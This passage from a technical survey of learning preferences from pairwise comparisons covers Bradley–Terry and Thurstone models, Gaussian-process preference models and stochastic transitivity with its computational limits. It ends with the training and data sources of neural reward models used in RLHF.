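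Both models normally assume that the person makes a new error in every comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested what happens when this is false. They gave each room temperature a single error, such as a draught in the house might cause, and kept it the same in all 80 comparisons. The standard model fitted these errors as if they were real preferences, and its estimates of the uncertainty in the resulting scores were much too low.

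### The likelihood and its maximum

Let $w_{ab}$ again be the number of comparisons in which people preferred a to b. The log-likelihood of a set of scores is

$$L(s) = \sum_{a \ne b} w_{ab} \log F(s_a - s_b).$$

For the Bradley–Terry model, log F(d) equals −log(1 + e^(−d)), so maximising L is the same as minimising the total logistic loss.

Any local maximum of this function is also a global maximum, because the function is concave. The second derivative of log F(d) is −F(d)(1 − F(d)), which is always negative, so each term is concave in a score difference, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change L, so we can require the scores to sum to zero. With this constraint, L has at most one maximum if the comparisons link all the options. The same holds for the Thurstone model.

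However, the likelihood may have no maximum. If A has never lost, raising its score always increases the likelihood, so the best score for A is infinite. The general condition uses a win graph, which has an arrow from a to b if a has beaten b at least once. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves that, for options linked by comparisons, finite best scores exist if and only if the win graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any option to any other.

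If the graph isn't strongly connected, some group of options has beaten outsiders but never lost to one. Raising every score in the group by 1 makes those wins more probable and leaves the differences within the group unchanged, so no finite scores can be best. If the graph is strongly connected, the best scores can't have a very wide gap between them, because some option below the gap has beaten one above it, and the model would give that win a probability close to zero.

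If a person never contradicts herself, no finite scores fit her answers best, because her favourite option never loses. Her answers are the easiest case for exact ranking, since sorting the options is enough. Statistical methods usually keep the scores finite by penalising large ones.

### An iterative algorithm

At the maximum, the slope of L is zero for every score. In the Bradley–Terry model this means that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With $p_a = e^{s_a}$, $n_{ab}$ for the number of comparisons between a and b, and $W_a$ for the total number of wins of a, the condition is

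$$W_a = \sum_b n_{ab}\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_b}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_a = \frac{W_a}{\sum_b n_{ab}/(p_a+p_b)}.$$

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo turned the second form into an algorithm in 1929. It starts with any positive numbers, puts them into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. The likelihood rises in every round until the numbers settle at the values that maximize it.

In the three-option dataset, A won 11 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 9. Starting from $p = 1$ for all three, the first round gives A the value 11/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.1, B the value 1.0 and C the value 0.9. Taking logarithms and shifting them to sum to zero gives the scores:

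| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.003 | −0.102 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.002 | −0.127 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.001 | −0.132 |
| Limit | 0.134 | 0 | −0.134 |

Each round takes time proportional to the number of different pairs that people compared. The algorithm can need many rounds on larger problems, but a rearranged version that Mark Newman published in 2023 reaches the same scores much faster. Rank Centrality, a method from Negahban and colleagues, uses the comparison results to build a random walk between options and derives the scores from that walk. Up to constant factors, Rank Centrality needs no more comparisons than the best possible method.

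### A cycle fitted with scores

The fitted scores put the three options in the order A, B, C, the same as the minimum-violation ranking. The probabilities fit less well:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The model predicts that A usually beats C, although A lost six of their ten comparisons. No scores can reproduce the cycle, and the Bradley–Terry model also requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Odds of 7 to 3 for both would imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or 84%. A actually won only 40% of its comparisons with C, so the fit moves all three preferences closer to 50%. The fitted model makes the data only 1.14 times as probable as coin tosses would.

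More comparisons in the same proportions would not change the scores. A thousand times as many would multiply L by a thousand, and the same scores would still maximize it. The extra data would, however, show that the model is wrong. With thirty comparisons, a standard likelihood-ratio test gives about a 6% chance of a mismatch at least this large if the model is correct, so the cycle could be due to random error. With 300 comparisons in the same proportions, the chance is less than one in a hundred million.

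### Scores for options nobody has compared

A model with a separate score for every option can't score a new one. A weighted sum of attributes can score new options but can't fit Alice's three preferred room temperatures. Benavoli and Azzimonti's Gaussian process can fit them. It starts with a distribution over score functions, called the prior, and updates it with the comparisons.

For any finite list of options, the prior gives the scores a joint normal distribution with mean zero. All that remains is to specify how strongly the scores of two options x and x′ are correlated. A common choice for one attribute is

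$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Benavoli and Azzimonti set the length scale ℓ to 1.5 °C for Alice. The score at 20 °C then has a correlation of 0.80 with the score at 21 °C, 0.41 with the score at 18 °C and 0.004 with the score at 15 °C. Learning that Alice likes 20 °C therefore raises the estimated score at 21 °C a lot and the estimate at 15 °C hardly at all.

The likelihood is the same as before, with u(x) − u(y) in place of the difference between two free scores. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over score functions after seeing the comparisons. Fast approximations replace the posterior with a normal distribution. Laplace's method, for example, centres it on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there. Comparisons make the posterior lopsided, so symmetric approximations are inaccurate. Benavoli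 and Azzimonti draw random samples from the posterior instead.

If Alice makes no errors, the posterior is the prior restricted to functions that satisfy all her comparisons. The sampler starts from one such function, draws a second function at random from the prior, and defines an ellipse through the two. It then calculates which part of the ellipse satisfies every comparison and picks a random point there, so it never discards a draw.

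The samples also show how certain each prediction is. None of Alice's 19 comparisons involved 18 °C, and the samples were split on whether she would prefer 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40 comparisons, none of them between those two temperatures, nearly all the samples correctly gave 20 °C the higher score. Another version of the model lets Alice answer "no noticeable difference" when two scores are within a fixed threshold of each other, so it can represent the coffee drinker who can't taste a single extra grain of sugar.

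Flexible score functions can improve predictions of real choices. For 679 trips between Montreal and Toronto by air, bus, car or train, a weighted sum of cost, travel times and frequency predicted 84% of the held-out choices, and a Gaussian process with the correlation formula above predicted 90%.

Built-in transitivity also helps when the person's preferences are transitive. In a simulation where Alice's score depended on temperature and humidity, the researchers trained three models on 130 comparisons. The Gaussian process, which gave each option a score, predicted 95% of new comparisons correctly. Two classifiers that took both options as input, one of them a small neural network, predicted 86% and 85%. When two training comparisons implied a third, the Gaussian process always predicted it correctly, and the classifiers did so 94% of the time.

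The standard computation takes cubic time because it inverts a table of correlations with one row and one column per option. Summarising the score function by its values at a limited number of "inducing points" can reduce this time. Benavoli and Azzimonti turned ratings of 650 films by 50 users into 2.68 million comparisons. A full table for all 32,500 combinations of film and user would have more than a billion entries. Using 800 inducing points and training on small batches of comparisons, their model correctly predicted 90% of the test comparisons, compared with 71% for a standard recommendation method. The model may have done better partly because it used the users' ages, sexes and professions, which the standard method didn't.

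### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes when the Bradley–Terry model can be exactly right. Each option a must have a positive number h(a) such that the odds that a is preferred to b equal h(a)/h(b) for every compared pair. This condition holds, for example, if one program writes the preferred responses and another independently writes the rejected ones. It may fail if someone produces each preferred response by editing the rejected one.

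If the condition fails, the fit approaches the closest Bradley–Terry model as the data grow. Let $q_{ab}$ be the true probability that people choose a over b, $p_{ab}$ the model's probability, and $m_{ab}$ the share of comparisons that involve this pair. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} m_{ab}\left[q_{ab}\log\frac{q_{ab}}{p_{ab}} + (1-q_{ab})\log\frac{1-q_{ab}}{1-p_{ab}}\right],$$

where the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

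Because of the weights $m_{ab}$, changing how often people compare each pair can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose that people compare A and C 100 times instead of 10, with C again winning 60%. The fitted scores become −0.154 for A, 0 for B and 0.154 for C, which reverses the order. The model now predicts that B usually beats A, even though A won 70% of their comparisons. The order C, B, A violates 54 of the 120 comparisons. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B each violate 50, which is the minimum, so the exact criterion also depends on how often people compare each pair.

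In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues generated comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model and from a distorted version of it. No set of scores can reproduce the distorted version's probabilities exactly, but the Bradley–Terry model closest to them is the original one. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the undistorted data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the distorted data. In both cases, the learned scores approached those of the original model.

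With limited data, accuracy depends on two further quantities. The margin is the true score difference between two options. A model orders a pair correctly if its error in that difference is smaller than the margin, so well-separated options tolerate larger errors. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons pin down the scores:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\text{average of } \big[(f(a)-f(b)) - (g(a)-g(b))\big]^2 \text{ over compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the options of interest}},$$

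where f and g are any two different score functions that the model allows. If λ is small, some pair of functions almost agrees on everything people compared but differs on the options that matter, and the data can hardly tell them apart. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error in score differences that is proportional to 1/λ. With one free score per option, λ is zero when the options split into groups that nobody has compared with each other.

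Large margins can reduce connectivity, because one-sided comparisons leave some pairs of options rarely compared under their sampling method. The researchers also tested both quantities on real data. They fitted weighted sums of features taken from a language model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and tested all four on the UltraFeedback dataset:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
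|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

High connectivity may explain why SHP did better than the first two datasets despite its smaller margin. But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from other differences between them, and the test answers came from another reward model rather than from people.

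### Pooled answers and majority preferences

Analysts often fit one set of scores to answers from many people. Negahban and colleagues instead give each user their own scores but assume that a few hidden features explain everyone's tastes, so each user's estimates also draw on the answers of similar users. An analyst who wants one ranking for the whole group needs to know whether the fitted scores reflect the group's preferences.

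Noothigattu and colleagues prove two results for models with one free score per option. The first is a form of Pareto efficiency. Suppose that a beats b more often than it loses to b, and that against every other option a has more wins and fewer losses than b. Then a's fitted score is at least as high as b's. If it were lower, swapping the two scores would increase the likelihood. The second is monotonicity, which means that an extra comparison in which a beats b never lowers a's score relative to any other option, and never raises b's. The extra comparison can still change the order of two other options.

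The models don't always follow the majority, even when the majorities form a ranking. In one of the paper's examples, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but both models put b first:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% | 41% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% | 77% |
| b over c | 91% | 83% | 83% |

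Option b's large win over c pushes their scores apart, while a's narrow wins keep a's score fairly close to both. Among random three-option datasets whose majority preferences form a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the options differently in 16.6% of cases and the Thurstone model in 17.8%.

When people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, because a higher score means more expected wins and fitting the model makes each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. This is the same as the Borda ranking, which adds up the points each option earns for its place in each voter's ranking. In Bredereck's five-voter example, the Bradley–Terry model would therefore put b first, unlike the Kemeny ranking. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a strong preference on one pair should outweigh a narrow majority on another.

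### Unanimous preferences and linear scores

The guarantee for unanimous preferences no longer holds if the scores are weighted sums of attributes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting such scores with logistic loss, or many other convex losses, can rank b above a even though everyone prefers a to b. This can happen even when each person's own preferences follow a weighted sum.

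Their counterexample uses three dishes with (spice, crunch) values of (2, 1) for A, (1, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. Two people like both attributes equally, so they rank the dishes A, B, C. A third dislikes spice and doesn't care about crunch, so she ranks them C, B, A. The Bradley–Terry fit to all three people's comparisons gives spice a weight of about 0.47 and crunch a weight of exactly zero.

If we add a near-copy of each dish, the overall balance of comparisons hardly changes. The copy of C has values (−0.01, 0.02), so it is slightly milder and crunchier than C. All three people prefer the copy, the first two because the extra crunch matters more to them than the lost spice, and the third because it is milder. But the model scores it about 0.005 lower than C because it has less spice. If each dish had its own free score, the fit could rank the copy above C. When scores are computed from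 weights, the fit would have to increase the weight on crunch, which would make its predictions worse for the larger differences among A, B and C.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that disagreement between people limits the size of the weights, because large weights incur a large loss on somebody's comparisons. The limited weights mainly fit differences that are large or common in the data, and can get small or rare ones wrong even if everyone agrees about them. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network or a polynomial of any fixed degree doesn't remove the problem.

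Unanimity is rare among many raters, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" can also be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response could then score higher than another despite being worse on every principle. For weighted sums, they show that better-balanced data can prevent this. Under suitable assumptions, the fitted scores agree with unanimous preferences if the attribute differences in the comparisons all have the same length and cover all directions equally, though the scores can still contradict a majority ranking.

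Ge and colleagues change the method instead. Their rule selects from the rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, prioritising those that place options with many majority wins near the top. It returns the majority ranking whenever one exists and some weighted sum can produce it.

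## Probability models that assume only an underlying order

A model with one score per option makes two assumptions: the options have an order, and a fixed formula turns score differences into probabilities. It is possible to drop the formula and keep only the order. The usual way is to assume strong stochastic transitivity. If a is above b in the order, people must choose a over any rival c at least as often as they choose b over c:

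$$P(a \succ c) \ge P(b \succ c) \quad\text{for every } c.$$

An option compared with itself is given a probability of 1/2, so setting c = b shows that people choose a over b at least half the time. Every model with one score per option satisfies the condition if the probability of choosing an option never falls as its score minus its rival's score increases, because an option with a higher score has a larger difference against every rival.

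Psychologists also use two weaker conditions. Suppose that people choose a over b, and b over c, at least half the time. The three versions then set different minimums for how often they choose a over c:

| Version | Minimum for a over c |
|---|---|
| Strong | the larger of the other two probabilities |
| Moderate | the smaller of the other two probabilities |
| Weak | 50% |

The weak version requires only that majority preferences are transitive (*Is Complexity the Problem?*, 2026). The three-option dataset fails even this version because its majorities form a cycle. In the previous section's example, the probabilities are 60% for a over b, 91% for b over c and 60% for a over c. These satisfy the moderate version but not the strong one, which would require at least 91% for a over c.

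*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* cites several experiments in which people's choices didn't fit any of the usual formulas. In one, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) rejected every formula they tried but found that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". This property can still fail when different attributes decide different pairs, as with the boxes of Christmas balls, or when the answers come from several people.

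### Four cars that no scores can fit

The same paper gives an example with four cars, which travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. Car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre, the person always chooses it. Otherwise she chooses by comfort, with some random error. The table shows how often she chooses the car in the row over the car in the column:

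| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 2 | 25% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Car 3 | 12.5% | 30% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Car 4 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |

The 70% for car 2 over car 3 follows if her choices by comfort fit a Bradley–Terry model, but the argument doesn't depend on that value. The probabilities increase along each row and decrease down each column, so they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

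No scores can reproduce these probabilities. She chooses car 1 over car 2 more often than car 3 over car 4, so the scores would need $s_1 - s_2 > s_3 - s_4$. Adding $s_2 - s_3$ to both sides gives $s_1 - s_3 > s_2 - s_4$. The model must then give car 1 over car 3 at least as high a probability as car 2 over car 4, but the true probabilities are 87.5% and 100%. Any model with one score per car therefore gets at least one of the four probabilities wrong by 6.25 percentage points or more, whatever formula it uses.

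With unlimited data and equally many comparisons of every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit would be:

| Comparison | True | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 75% | 74% |
| 1 over 3 | 87.5% | 91% |
| 1 over 4 | 100% | 97% |
| 2 over 3 | 70% | 78% |
| 2 over 4 | 100% | 91% |
| 3 over 4 | 62.5% | 74% |

The model gets the order right, but it overstates how often she chooses car 3 over car 4 and understates how often she chooses car 2 over car 4. Replacing each car with a large group of similar cars gives examples of any size in which the average error of every score model stays above a fixed level.

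Score models also fail on a simpler pattern, in which the better option wins 90% of the time in every pair. Equal win rates would require equal score gaps, but the gap between the first and third options is the sum of the gaps between the first and second and between the second and third. In simulations with this pattern, the error of a fitted Thurstone model didn't shrink as the number of options grew.

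### Estimating every probability from one comparison per pair

Estimation seems much harder without the formula, because there are n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities to estimate instead of the n − 1 free parameters of a score model. Suppose people compare each pair once and we estimate the whole table of probabilities. We measure the error by the average squared difference between the true and estimated probabilities over all n² entries.

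*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* proves that the lowest achievable worst-case error for stochastically transitive models is between a constant times 1/n and a constant times (log n)²/n. For the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, it is proportional to 1/n. If computing time is ignored, the more general models therefore increase this error by at most logarithmic factors.

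In the worst case, no method's average error can shrink faster than 1/n, because the data may contain little information about neighbours in the order. If the better option always wins except between neighbours, the probability for each neighbouring pair can be anything from 50% to 100%. One comparison per pair can't determine these probabilities, so about n of the table's n² entries are poorly estimated, and the average error is proportional to 1/n.

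A least-squares estimator comes close to this limit. For each possible order of the options, it finds the table closest to the data among those whose entries rise along the rows and fall down the columns. Each of these is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. The estimator then keeps the table with the smallest squared error. Trying n! orders increases the risk of fitting noise, but the added error depends on the logarithm of n!, which is less than n log n. Averaged over the n² entries, the added error is only about (log n)/n.

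Searching every order is practical only when there are few options. The researchers suspect that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute this estimate, but they haven't proved it.

The result requires the strong version of transitivity. Under the moderate version, the worst-case error of every method stays above a constant however many options there are. To see why, suppose the options are numbered from best to worst and every probability is fixed at 50%, except for pairs in which the better option has an odd number and the worse one an even number. For any such pair, every option in between is tied with at least one of the two, so the moderate condition requires only that the better option win at least half the time. About a quarter of all pairs can therefore take any value from 50% to 100% independently of one another, and each is compared only once, which is too little data to estimate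 its probability accurately.

### Why minimising violations doesn't solve it

One can first find the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, and then fit the table. This works when the better option in every pair wins with a probability well above 50%, as in noisy sorting. The error is at most a constant times (log n)²/n if the first step uses Braverman and Mossel's algorithm, which is impractically slow.

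Without that assumption, even an exact minimum-violation ranking can be badly wrong. Suppose 300 options form three groups of 100. Groups A and B win equally often against each other, but A always beats C, while B beats C only 75% of the time. An option in A wins all 100 of its comparisons with C, and an option in B wins about 75, so the two are easy to tell apart. But, as with two neighbouring options, only the comparisons between A and B affect which group should come first, so neither order has an advantage in expected violations. Least squares also uses the results against C.

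### Statistical and computational limits

A statistical-computational gap exists if the data contain enough information for a certain accuracy, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reach it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls this gap "possible-but-hard". The best-known example is the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of people who all know each other in an otherwise random network of n people. With unlimited time, one can find the group if it is large compared with log n. The known polynomial-time algorithms need a group of about √n people. In a network of a million people, the base-2 logarithm of n is about 20 and √n is 1,000.

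NP-hardness doesn't settle whether such a gap exists, because it concerns the hardest possible inputs and these data are random. Researchers often rely instead on a conjecture, described in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025), that for many problems, polynomials in the data of degree about log n work as well as any polynomial-time algorithm. Under this conjecture, a problem is probably hard if no such polynomial works. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproves a version of the conjecture, so the failure of these polynomials is weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed.

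For strong stochastic transitivity, the evidence for a gap was indirect from the start. In *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations*, Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2019) trace the conjecture to a result about a related question. If the planted clique problem is hard, no fast algorithm can adapt to easier tables better than one particular estimator does. This result led several researchers to expect a gap in average squared error too. Faster methods have since closed much of that gap.

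### Faster methods, from n^(−1/2) to n^(−5/6)

Carpentier and Verzelen list the total squared error over the whole table. Dividing by n² gives the average error. Leaving out logarithmic and similarly slow-growing factors, the worst-case rates are:

| Method | Total error | Average error | Effect of ten times as many options on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins, or keeping strong patterns | $n^{3/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | divided by 3.2 |
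| Comparing options on blocks of rivals (2018) | $n^{5/4}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | divided by 5.6 |
| Using patterns across the whole table (2020, 2023) | $n^{7/6}$ | $n^{-5/6}$ | divided by 6.8 |
| Searching all orders | $n$ | $n^{-1}$ | divided by 10 |

More options reduce the error because each one also brings a comparison with every other option.

The simplest method counts each option's wins, ranks the options by their totals, and fits a table of win probabilities to that order. Each total includes n comparisons, so its random error is about √n, and the method can put two options in the wrong order when their expected totals differ by about that much. In the worst case, the whole difference comes from about √n rivals that one option always beats and the other never beats. Each misplaced option then adds about √n to the total squared error, so n misplaced options add about $n^{3/2}$.

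Singular value thresholding reaches the same rate without estimating an order. It writes the table of results as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern assigns a number to every row and every column, and each entry is the product of its row's and column's numbers. Random noise produces patterns of strength up to about 2√n, so the method removes those weaker than 2.1√n and shrinks the rest. Keeping k patterns leaves a noise error of about k/n, and dropping the others adds up to about 1/k. The sum is smallest when k is about √n, which gives an error of about $n^{-1/2}$. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* proves that no choice of threshold improves this worst-case rate. In the paper's simulations, the method did better than the Thurstone model when no scores fitted the data, but worse when the data came from a Thurstone model.

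**Comparing options on blocks of rivals.** Total wins can hide a difference that shows up only against certain rivals. Suppose there are 10,000 options, and X beats a particular hundred of them 90% of the time while Y beats them 60%. X and Y do equally well against the other options. X is expected to win 30 more comparisons in total, but the standard deviation of that difference can be as much as 70. Against the hundred rivals alone, the expected difference is still 30 and the standard deviation is less than 6.

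The method of Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018), in *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier*, makes use of this. It works in four steps:

1. Use half of the data to group rivals with similar totals into blocks, merging small blocks until they contain roughly √n rivals.
2. With the other half, compare every two options on their total wins and on their wins within each block.
3. Draw an arrow between two options if any of these differences is too large to be noise.
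4. Find an order that agrees with all the arrows, and fit the table to it.

The algorithm takes time proportional to $n^{2.5}$ and has an average error of about $n^{-3/4}$.

*Better Algorithms for Estimating Non-Parametric Models in Crowd-Sourcing and Rank Aggregation* (Liu and Moitra, 2020) describes an error of $n^{-3/4}$ as a natural barrier for methods that order two options using only those two options' results. The difference between two options may be too small to detect from their rows of the table, even within a block. But if many options share the same small advantage against the same rivals, the combined pattern can be detected despite the noise. Liu and Moitra's algorithm uses such patterns to sort options into clusters, then into smaller clusters, and reaches an error of about $n^{-5/6}$ in nearly linear time.

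### The isotonic model

The isotonic model assumes less than strong stochastic transitivity. It was designed for experts answering questions, and requires only that a better expert is at least as likely as a worse one to answer each question correctly. The questions need no order, so one group of experts may find question 1 easier than question 2 while another finds it harder. Strong stochastic transitivity is the special case in which the options being compared take the place of both the experts and the questions, and both follow the same order.

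Researchers had conjectured a gap for this model too, but Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023) proved in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* that there is none. Their algorithm repeatedly refines a partial ranking. Suppose it has placed a group of experts above some experts and below others, but hasn't ordered the experts within the group. On each question, the group's success rates must lie between those of the experts below and above it. If these bounds are close together, everyone in the group does about equally well on that question, so the question can't help to order them. The algorithm drops such questions, which removes much of the noise, and then looks for shared patterns in the rest. It uses these patterns to weight the questions when comparing two experts.

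With n experts and n questions, this gives the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors:

| Task | Best possible average error | Polynomial-time methods |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic model: ranking the experts | $n^{-5/6}$ | $n^{-5/6}$ |
| Isotonic model: estimating the table | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| Strong stochastic transitivity: either task | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-5/6}$ |

Ranking error here is the average squared difference between two versions of the true table, one sorted by the estimated order and the other by the true order. Swapping two nearly equal experts therefore adds little error.

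Detecting whether any expert does better than guessing is simpler than ranking the experts, but in the isotonic model this task does seem to have a gap. Carpentier and Verzelen use low-degree polynomials to argue that fast algorithms can't always do it, even when the data contain enough information. This doesn't contradict the result on ranking, because the data can be good enough to detect that some experts are better but too noisy for any method to rank them.

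### The remaining gap

The algorithm by Pilliat and colleagues also applies to strong stochastic transitivity, where it matches Liu and Moitra's rate and can handle missing comparisons. Its rate of $n^{-5/6}$ is the best possible for ranking in the isotonic model, so researchers will have to use the fact that the rivals are ordered too to prove a faster rate under strong stochastic transitivity. Fast optimal algorithms exist for a related model in which the order of the questions is known in advance.

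In their December 2025 survey, Carpentier and Verzelen describe the problem as open when experts and questions each have their own unknown order. They report the same gap between rates for strong stochastic transitivity, and the question still appears open in late 2026. A better algorithm could close the gap, or a proof could show that no fast algorithm can.

Mao and colleagues proved in 2019 that the gap closes if people repeat the comparisons often enough, because their block method then becomes optimal up to logarithmic factors.

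If people make N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from n options, the best possible error is about n/N, and fast methods reach about $(n/N)^{5/6}$. With at most about one comparison per pair, the difference between these rates is small at ordinary sizes. For a thousand options and one comparison per pair, the rate for fast methods is only about three times the best possible rate. The upper bound on the error of the exhaustive search also includes a factor of (log n)², which is about 48 at this size, so the rates alone don't determine which method would be more accurate in practice.

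## Neural reward models

A neural reward model learns a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Learning a separate score for each response would be of little use, because a chatbot seldom gives the same response twice. The model uses the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability of each choice, but a neural network computes the scores from the text itself, because no short list of attributes describes what makes one text better than another.

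*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces the approach to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017. Long Ouyang and colleagues then showed with InstructGPT how much it could improve language models. Developers first train a language model to imitate good responses, then train a reward model on people's comparisons, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the language model in the last stage the policy.

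### One training step

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to predict the next word. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual change: a new last layer converts the hidden state at the end of the response into a single number, the reward r. For a prompt x with preferred response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is again the logistic loss, written here with σ for the logistic function:

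$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (1, 3) for the preferred response and (3, 1) for the rejected one, and the last layer weights them by 0.4 and 0.2. The rewards are then 1.0 and 1.4, so the model wrongly scores the rejected response higher and assigns the recorded choice a probability of σ(−0.4) ≈ 40.1%.

The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − 0.401) times the difference between the hidden states, (−2, 2), which gives (1.197, −1.197). Training moves the weights a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight falls by 0.120 and the second rises by 0.120:

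| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.400 and 0.200 | 0.280 and 0.320 |
| Reward of preferred response | 1.000 | 1.239 |
| Reward of rejected response | 1.400 | 1.161 |
| Probability of the recorded choice | 40.1% | 52.0% |
| Loss | 0.913 | 0.654 |

In a real network, the same step also adjusts the weights in the earlier layers, which produce the hidden states. The last layer computes a weighted sum of attributes, like the linear utilities of earlier sections, but the network learns the attributes, so nobody has to specify them. The learned attributes are hard to interpret, so researchers have tried to extract rules from such networks.

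The network processes two texts for each comparison, so the time needed for one pass through the data grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. One pass is often enough, although in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two passes.

The loss of a neural reward model is convex in the rewards but not in the weights of the whole network, so training from different starting points can produce different models. Unlike an integer programming solver, training also gives no bound on how much lower the loss could have been.

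### Who supplies the comparisons

The largest datasets contain millions of comparisons, far more than anyone could pay experts to make:

| Reward models | Comparisons | Who made the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 40 million, of which 26 million passed the filters | mostly AI models, guided by a smaller set that people checked |
| WorldPM | 15 million | forum users, by voting |
| InternLM2 | over 2.4 million | people and AI models |

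The InternLM2 figure comes from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

For WorldPM, Wang, Lin and colleagues paired answers to the same question on the forum StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. Nobody compared the two answers directly, and a vote can depend on when an answer appeared as well as on its quality.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from public datasets of comparisons. Human annotators checked some of these, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decisions themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the checked comparisons it got wrong and looked for similar ones in the unchecked data. Language models prompted with examples of human decisions labelled these similar comparisons. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. Reward models and language models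 checked the remaining tens of millions without human annotators.

### What more data and larger networks improve

More comparisons help only if the labels are good. Liu and colleagues tested this on an early version of their data. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the model, while adding filtered comparisons kept improving it. Trained on about 290,000 filtered comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

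Human checking contributed most of the gain in a single round of the process. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines and search tools raised it by 3.2. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because scores for the sets of comparisons used in this test differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with.

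Larger networks did better on the same data. Among the Skywork models built on Qwen3, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 85.8, so the choice of starting model mattered almost as much as a thirteenfold increase in size.

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the forum votes and found that the benefit of scale depended on the test:

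- On responses with planted errors or irrelevant content, more data reduced the loss at every size.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion model improved steadily, the 7-billion model improved on only some tests, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
- On matters of taste, more data didn't help at any size.

The last result matters most for preference learning. It arose partly because some people and AI judges favour long, heavily formatted responses, while the model relied less on length and formatting as training went on. Correcting for style put the largest model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more data still brought no improvement.

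The forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training. After further training on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, the 72-billion-parameter model correctly ordered 77.2% of pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, against 69.9% without the forum data. The gain shrank to less than four percentage points with 800,000 further comparisons.

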